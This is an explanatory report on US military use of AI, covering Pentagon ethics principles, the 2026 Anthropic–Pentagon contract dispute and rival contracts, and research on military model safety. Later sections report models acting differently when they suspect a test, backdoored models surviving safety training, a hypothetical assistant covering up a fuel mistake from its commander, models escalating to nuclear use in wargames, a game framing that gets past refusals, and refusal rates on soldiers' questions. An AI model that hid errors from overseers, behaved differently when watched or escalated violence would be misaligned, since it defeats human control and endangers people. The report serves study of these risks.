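On 24 February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for its use of AI, in combat and elsewhere. U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives each a one-word name:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what AI systems do.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
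- **Traceable:** the relevant personnel understand how a system works, and its methods, data and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

The dates fit the view that the protest led to the Pentagon's AI principles. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, defence leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, for a set of principles in July 2018, the month after Google's announcement. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* states that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made the request following the revolt at Google. Klare's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use* adds that the Pentagon hoped to encourage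 AI experts to support military programmes. Defense One also called the effort partly a response to Maven. PBS reported that when the department adopted the principles, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the head of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said they were helping to regain the technology industry's support.

The board's executive director, Josh Marcuse, gave a different account, telling Defense One that the demand had come from inside the department, particularly its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, with Mattis's full support. The published recommendations, Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, do not mention Google or Maven. They cite the brittleness of AI systems, competition with China and Russia, and a departmental AI strategy that had made military ethics and AI safety one of its five pillars. Many other organisations were publishing AI principles by then,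 so the Pentagon might have done so anyway.

Both accounts can be true, because an official may ask for principles in response to a supplier's withdrawal. Most likely, the department would eventually have written principles of some kind, but the protest led it to write them sooner and gave officials the added reason of reassuring companies. Internal papers from before the protest that already proposed such principles would weaken this explanation.

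Ethical reassurance may have mattered less to companies than officials thought. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and Bowne identified its contract law and buying procedures as among the most significant obstacles to working with it.

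If the protest did hasten the principles, it also helped produce a detailed case for military funding of safety research. The board made 12 recommendations alongside its principles, including a university research programme on AI safety, security and robustness, an annual conference on the same subjects, reliability benchmarks, better testing and evaluation, and studies of how to make AI results reproducible. When the Pentagon announced that it was adopting the principles, it did not commit to funding any of this research.

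The department also softened the board's wording. The board had wanted it to avoid unintended bias that would harm people, and the department changed this to minimising bias. It also dropped the word "escalatory" from the board's description of behaviour that would be a reason to shut a system down. Suchman called the principles "a bit of an ethics-washing project" because "appropriate" judgment could mean many things. Shanahan answered that they were broad on purpose, so that soldiers would not be bound by specific restrictions that might go out of date.

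The principles lost much of their standing within six years. In 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO) still promised in *Responsible AI* to develop and deploy only AI aligned with them. The department's January 2026 AI strategy did not mention ethical use. It also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy did not explicitly withdraw the older preference for meaningful human control of weapons, so commanders are left to work out how to apply that preference alongside the strategy.

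### Companies loosen their own limits

By then several developers had relaxed their own rules. OpenAI's usage policy had banned both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. The company removed the military ban on 10 January 2024, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first reported. OpenAI kept a rule against using its service to harm oneself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

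An OpenAI spokesperson explained the company's policy change to Army Technology by saying that it was already working with DARPA on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. Under the old policy, it had been unclear whether "military" covered such work. The project began while the ban was in force, so by OpenAI's account the ban created uncertainty but did not prevent the work. A ban this broad can still discourage useful defensive research. Google's 2018 list avoided the problem by explicitly permitting cybersecurity work.

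OpenAI also said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. The Decoder reported that the company's spokesperson would not say whether the rule against harming others prohibited all military use. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the new language was vague and left unclear how OpenAI would enforce it. She also objected to OpenAI making the change while militaries were using AI to target civilians in Gaza.

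The licence for Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run, prohibits military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for US agencies and contractors working on national security. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, arguing that responsible use of open models would promote global security and help the United States lead in AI. Mobile World Live reported that Meta extended the offer to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand but kept the general prohibition.

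The prohibition was hard to enforce because Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. Days before Clegg's announcement, it emerged that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model without permission. Openness does help safety research by letting people outside Meta test the models for faults without asking the company for access.

Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). In that post, titled *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and senior vice president James Manyika justified the revision partly on the grounds that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks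 companies could follow. They also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies should work with governments that share their values to support national security.

The common frameworks Google cites do not justify removing the bans. Its example, a risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST, helps an organisation assess and reduce risks but does not specify which products to refuse. In 2018 Google weighed benefits against risks for technologies that might cause overall harm, but excluded weapons whatever the benefits. Since the revision, it has weighed benefits and risks case by case, within what it calls widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also promises "appropriate human oversight", as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025).

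Critics attacked both the reversal and the new language. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC, a US privacy group, accused Google of breaking its promise and said that the vague wording now allowed AI for weapons and surveillance. Senator Markey's office also called the language vague in a letter.

The change was especially awkward for Hassabis. He has said that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the deal included a promise that no DeepMind technology would serve military or intelligence purposes. In 2018 he signed the pledge on autonomous weapons. The post he wrote with Manyika mentions neither commitment. The pledge covers only autonomous weapons, so DeepMind could do a good deal of other military work without breaking it. The 2014 promise was much broader, but the companies never published its terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had an end date or whether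 the companies later changed it.

Google's safety research continued throughout. In the post announcing the new principles, Google also mentioned more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety, and introduced an updated Frontier Safety Framework, its procedure for managing severe risks from its most capable models. The framework now covered the risk that a system might deliberately undermine human control. Google (2026) describes further safety work under the revised principles. Google does not say how many of these studies concern military conditions, or how many it would have produced had it kept its limits or never adopted them. Nothing in these reports suggests that the amount of safety research depended on the weapons ban.

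## What did the 2026 dispute over military use limits do to safety terms?

Google left Project Maven because many of its staff objected to the work. Anthropic wanted to keep its military work in 2026 but lost it because it would not drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use its models. Within about two months, OpenAI and Google had agreements that mention the same two uses in different words, which allows a comparison of terms before and after a refusal. The comparison is rough because nobody has published a complete contract. Anthropic's terms are known from a court's findings, OpenAI's mainly from excerpts the company chose to release, and Google's from press reports.

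### How the dispute unfolded

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages about these deals, many heavily redacted, that were released through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build tools for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to exchanges that matter for safety research. The department could give them test datasets for military tasks and briefings on its missions, and in return they would report on how their models performed, take part in simulated crises and forecast the dangers of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the firms' forecasts so far had little evidence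 behind them and wanted independent assessment instead. The documents record what the parties promised, which may differ from what they delivered.

Judge Rita Lin describes Anthropic's earlier work with the department in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the government disputed little of her account. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for these customers, even allowing offensive cyber operations, but it always kept its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those bans were in force.

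In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of them. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to AI developers generally in the department's new AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". From then on, any developer that wanted use limits was asking for an exception to policy.

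Amodei made his case in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he made the argument about reliability that he later repeated in public. On surveillance, he wrote that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also wrote that AI had made things possible that existing law did not address, an objection that a promise to obey the law cannot answer.

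Michael worried about losing control during operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. News reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally that military operations become uncertain when a supplier the military relies on reserves control over lawful uses.

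On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats conflict, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to national security.

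Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the Pentagon had no interest in the two forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he meant it, the dispute was over who could rule out a use, and accepting Anthropic's terms would have had little immediate effect on military operations.

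On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer ordered its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

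### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The case before Judge Lin concerned a law that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising them, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied the law.

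Lin based her ruling partly on technical facts. Once Anthropic supplies a model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model stays the same until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but did not restore its contract.

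In the other case, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. By Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas read the law to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever that person's motives. Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not help its case, because the company shapes each new version through training and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas also took seriously the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down and making military operations fail. The majority saw no retaliation, concluding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract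 term, not for its views on regulation.

This interpretation could apply well beyond Anthropic. If training a model to decline harmful requests can count as manipulation, an official could treat a supplier's safety work as a security risk whenever they disagree about what the model should decline. The ruling does not make alignment training unlawful, and the majority was considering a company that had openly refused a contract term. But it gives cautious suppliers a reason to keep quiet about limits they have trained into a model, or to leave them out.

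Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers deceptive and subversive acts. On her reading, it would not cover an honest contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between giving in to the Secretary and being officially labeled a threat to national security.

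On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

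Parts of the department reportedly kept using Anthropic's models after the order to remove Claude. The 180-day deadline passed at the start of September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. In March, after the ban, US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. This may not have broken Hegseth's rule, since his announcement allowed up to six months of continued service. By April, according to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin found such dealings hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

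The designation may also have affected what researchers are willing to say. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies wrote that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. Lin accepted that the measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking. This is evidence of fear among people with a stake in the case, but it does not show how much research or criticism anyone has withheld.

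### The terms that replaced Anthropic's

OpenAI signed for classified use on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement, and published its account the next day. Google followed in late April. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including SpaceX, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. The replacement was less complete than that list makes it look, since a Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreements, with contracts to follow.

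Three sets of terms are known well enough to compare.

| | Anthropic, until the break | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | "Should not be used" for them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance forbidden | Intentional domestic surveillance forbidden, "consistent with applicable laws" | Mass surveillance covered by the same sentence as weapons |
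| Who may change safety settings | Anthropic trains each new version but cannot alter a deployed one | OpenAI, at its full discretion | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |
| Who can check compliance | The department | The department, and OpenAI through software it runs itself | No checking right for Google reported |
| Role of the developer's safety staff | They respond to the department's feedback on new versions | Security-cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop" | None reported |
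| Evidence | Court findings | OpenAI's excerpts and redacted papers | Press reports |

Anthropic had the clearest prohibitions but almost no means of enforcing them. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If the department had broken either limit, Anthropic might never have found out, and its safety researchers would then have learned nothing from the case.

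In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argued that it had done better than other labs, which it criticised for relying mainly on usage policies. That is a fair description of what Lin later found at Anthropic. OpenAI said it would run its models on cloud servers behind its own "safety stack", the filters and other controls around a model. These include classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests and that OpenAI can update. Its cleared engineers would work with the government, and its safety researchers would help improve the system. If this works as described, OpenAI can see misuse that Anthropic could not.

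The wording of OpenAI's limits is weaker. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and its ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The department could therefore narrow the ban by changing its own policy. OpenAI says the agreement refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing. The published excerpts give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but the phrase about when human control is required has no date, so OpenAI's assurance may depend on clauses it has not released.

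OpenAI also relies on limiting where the model runs. It says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon, which the contract does not allow. That would stop the military from running the model aboard a drone that has lost its communications. It would not by itself stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets for connected weapons. To prevent that, OpenAI would depend on its classifiers, its staff and the contract.

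The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, again within existing legal authorities. After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to stronger language, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they had not yet formally signed it. The new text forbids deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. This was a real improvement, because buying data was an obvious way around the earlier wording. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so it does not address Amodei's warning about a model that collects more than its user intended.

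Outsiders cannot confirm how much OpenAI's safety staff can do. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither OpenAI nor the government would release the contract. The version released since then confirms that OpenAI engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, but officials blacked out its entire section on "System Oversight". Engineers who help soldiers use a model do a different job from researchers who look for its failures, and the public text does not give those researchers power to stop a deployment. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

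Google's contract appears to give the developer the least control. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported its terms, and other outlets repeated them. In the sentence on weapons and surveillance, quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for" these uses. That sentence is broader than OpenAI's weapons clause in that it names target selection. But it makes an exception for uses with "appropriate human oversight", apparently even mass surveillance, and nobody has reported a definition of "appropriate". The contract also gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

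Google's duty to help adjust safety settings and filters on request may matter more to safety research than any of this wording. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this duty with OpenAI's full discretion. Google's engineers would know which safeguards the military wanted changed and could learn from this how their methods fare in military use, but they might also have to weaken a safeguard they thought necessary. The papers released on Google and xAI contain no section on oversight, but they do not include either company's contract for classified networks, so this is weak evidence that no such section exists.

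Because developers see so little, much of the checking falls to the government. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians. It adds that Congress and the public often cannot see whether military AI stays within the laws of war. According to Axios, Congress was also far from passing its own limits when Google signed. The protection offered by a contract that defers to law and department policy depends on what those rules require and how well officials enforce them.

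### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon had also wanted changes to the models themselves. In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* disclosed a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI was to test, evaluate and refine them. The article does not explain which requests the department had in mind or what refusal rate would count as minimal.

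OpenAI denies that it accepted this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department and that the department had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. But the records request asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

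The government gave several answers. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the under secretary, suggested that the document might be a draft but was unsure. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman then said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true whether OpenAI had rejected the phrase or the parties had later replaced it.

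The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models, but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to build them. OpenAI's signature on 6 February counts against its account, though the version of P00003 it signed may have differed from the one released. The contract signed on 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but officials redacted everything beneath it. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the documents and the contradictory answers came from the government.

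A model with a low refusal rate is not always less safe. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. An armed force would meet many more such refusals. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it for help prioritising drone strikes. That is an appropriate response to an anonymous member of the public, but a military might reasonably want a different one. Khlaaf was more pessimistic about the clause and thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards".

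The contract's wording partly supports her worry, because it sets a goal for refusals in general. A developer can meet that goal by teaching a model to recognise legitimate military work, which is difficult, or more easily by teaching it to decline almost nothing. A better specification would measure both how often the model refuses proper requests and how often it carries out requests it should refuse. The released text mentions only refusals, so a team working to it would have little contractual reason to study the second kind of error, which can get people killed.

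### Did the refusal raise the standard or lower it?

One reading is that Anthropic's partial refusal set a public standard that other suppliers had to respond to. OpenAI's conduct fits this reading well. It announced red lines on the same two uses and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. It compared its safeguards with Anthropic's by name and replied to Anthropic's arguments. It also strengthened its surveillance terms within three days of signing. Google's contract names the same two uses. The Altoona Mirror (2026) reported that one of the companies in the May deals said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

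OpenAI might have asked for much of this anyway. It described its red lines as ones that several labs generally share, and it says it held back from classified work until its safeguards were ready. The surveillance amendment is the best evidence of outside influence because it followed so soon after public criticism. Critics could readily compare OpenAI with Anthropic, whose refusal had been in the news all week. The refusal's influence on how strictly the terms bind is harder to see. Anthropic's terms forbade the two uses outright, whereas OpenAI's weapons clause depends on existing rules and Google's sentence on both uses stops applying once there is "appropriate" oversight.

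The safety terms became weaker in their wording, but probably not because Anthropic's refusal removed the most safety-minded supplier. Hegseth's January strategy had already demanded "any lawful use" from every supplier, and he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. If Anthropic had accepted the demand, its two prohibitions would have gone as well, probably with less public argument about what should replace them.

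The department lost Anthropic's help. The company had been answering the military's feedback on each new model and had offered to work on making autonomous weapons more reliable. How much this set back safety research depends on how well others fill the gap, and OpenAI at least has promised to assign its own safety researchers. It is also debatable whether Anthropic was the most safety-minded supplier, because it published firmer limits than its rivals but had less ability to check compliance than OpenAI says it has. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that both companies had signed contracts covering "autonomous systems" long before they spoke of firm red lines, which in her view casts doubt on those limits.

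The government's response probably did more damage than Anthropic's refusal. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth could have let Anthropic go on those terms. Anthropic says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. As long as the appeals ruling stands, any supplier that considers refusing a use has to allow for a similar penalty.

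Suppliers still seem to have some room to bargain. OpenAI and Google both signed after the January strategy and accepted lawful use as the general rule, but their terms differ greatly on who controls the safety settings. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every lab. If Google had the same offer, it either turned down OpenAI's stronger terms or traded them for something else. Neither company has explained the difference.

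## Do safety methods tested on civilian uses hold up in military ones?

The companies that signed with the Pentagon in 2026 had developed their safety methods mostly on civilian users. If those methods work equally well in war, the armed forces lose little when a developer stays out of military work, because anyone can apply what it publishes. Researchers have only begun to test whether the methods work as well in war. Most of their evidence comes from simulations and question sets, and very little comes from deployed models.

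### Why civilian training may not carry over

Developers usually train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS's *Off Target* points out that military work often requires the opposite. A model may have to withhold information from a user who lacks clearance, help to deceive an enemy, or support the use of force against some people but not others. Armed forces expect their human personnel to do these things when authorised, and to be truthful and law-abiding otherwise. Training a model to make the same exceptions is harder than training it never to make them, because the exceptions can spread to situations where nobody authorised them.

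Combat also differs from most of a model's training, so it is more likely to expose a wrong goal that went unnoticed there. CNAS suggests, more tentatively, that stories of rogue AI in the training data could be a particular problem for military models. There is some evidence that such stories encourage misaligned behaviour, and an army's model resembles the machines in them more than a shopping assistant does.

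Tests may not reveal such faults. In some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. Anthropic's researchers also trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. These models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A military tester who receives only the finished model could miss a fault like this, so CNAS wants developers to give buyers verifiable evidence of how they trained the model.

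These experiments show that such failures can happen, but researchers ran them in civilian or artificial settings. The claim that the risk is higher in military settings is an inference, and CNAS itself says few studies have examined it. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon openly accepts the risk, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

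### A secret and two users

The difficulty shows in a hypothetical case where an army headquarters uses a planning assistant with access to the whole plan. A river crossing in the north is a feint, and the real attack will come in the south. A haulage contractor without clearance asks where to deliver fuel. The assistant should give the delivery instructions without revealing the plan. An hour later, after the assistant has sent half the fuel to the wrong depot, the commander asks how the deliveries are going. The assistant should answer fully and admit the mistake.

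Suppose the assistant's trainers gave it a good mark whenever an uncleared user learned nothing secret, and a bad mark for every leak. At least three rules would have earned full marks:

1. Withhold a fact from anyone who is not cleared for it.
2. Withhold any fact whose disclosure has led to a bad mark.
3. Tell each user whatever causes the least trouble.

The rules lead to different answers only when the commander asks about something awkward, so if the training contained only uncleared users, or commanders who asked easy questions, the trainers could not tell which rule the assistant had learned. The software agent that learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin had the same problem. An assistant that had learned the first rule would report the misplaced fuel, but one that had learned either of the others might cover it up, and the commander would have no obvious sign of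 it.

The trainers could respond with matched cases, in which a contractor, the commander and someone posing as the commander all ask about the same fact. They would then count both the secrets the assistant leaked and the facts it kept from someone entitled to them, because counting only leaks would reward an assistant for hiding things from everybody.

They could also teach it to say openly that it cannot discuss a subject, which keeps the secret without lying. This works unless the refusal reveals something. If the assistant refuses to discuss the south but talks freely about the north, the contractor can guess where the attack will come. It would have to refuse to discuss both or tell a cover story, and only the cover story requires training in deception.

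The simplest protection is ordinary access control outside the model. When the contractor logs in, the system can give the assistant only the delivery schedule, so that it has no secret information to reveal. However, this makes the assistant less useful for any task that depends on the real plan.

Much of this is familiar from civilian life, where a hospital's assistant must not show one patient's records to another. CNAS notes that the leading developers already write rules about whose instructions take priority and train their models to apply them in context, so civilian methods partly solve the problem. Realistic test cases are the main thing civilian developers lack, because the rules about who may know what in a real headquarters are often secret too.

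### Language models in simulated wars

Most experiments on military behaviour have tested whether language models push a crisis towards war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, interacted over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

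Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, answered that users could prevent much of this escalation. They reran the game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and measured an average escalation score of 6.37 per nation. Turning down the randomness of the model's output cut the score to 3.33. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut it to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict the use of large language models in national security were premature.

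The result is encouraging but narrow. It comes from one model and ten runs of each version, and the nations still grew more hostile as the game went on. The instruction that more than halved the score added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, so a careless or aggressive instruction of the same length might raise the score just as easily.

Larger models have not proved reliably less likely to escalate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when random accidents in the simulation made its chosen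 attacks more severe. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have called the model cautious. The two sets of games also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

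A buyer also cannot rely on asking a model once. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. The researchers came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also develops military decision systems. They varied the country the model was advising and the wording of the question, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of questions. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers in these scenarios, and nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This may reflect North Korea's actual strategic position or a stereotype in the training data, and the researchers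 could not determine which.

Models also differ widely in how many civilian targets they select in simulations. In Drinkall (2025), *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a test can mislead. Twenty models played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Chupilkin varied five facts, such as the chance of success and whether civilian casualties would be high or low, and collected 12,800 ratings. For half of the ratings, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

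The sentence also changed which factors most affected the ratings. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on ratings from 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly rise overall. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were being deceptive, and such a blunt sentence may simply have worked as an instruction to be peaceful. Either way, an evaluator who announced the purpose of the test would have measured behaviour that a planning officer might never see, because the officer would not begin with that sentence.

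The game format can also get models to answer questions they would otherwise refuse. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study took part once the question became a move in an academic game. Wargame studies therefore often measure what models do after this first safeguard has failed. The results are still relevant because military staff run wargames as part of their job and could bypass the same safeguard unintentionally.

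All these experiments show models behaving erratically in military scenarios, but none included a civilian version for comparison, so they do not show that safety training works less well in military settings. A direct test would give a model the same dilemma in a hospital or bank and in a military headquarters, then compare its behavior.

### How often models refuse military requests

Refusals provide more direct evidence that civilian training can fit military work badly. EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for armed forces, asked US Army veterans to write 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports how 31 public models and three military ones responded. The highest refusal rate was 98.2 per cent, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The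 table gives a selection of the results. Where the figures do not add up to 100, in the remaining cases the model avoided the question, returned a blank or lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
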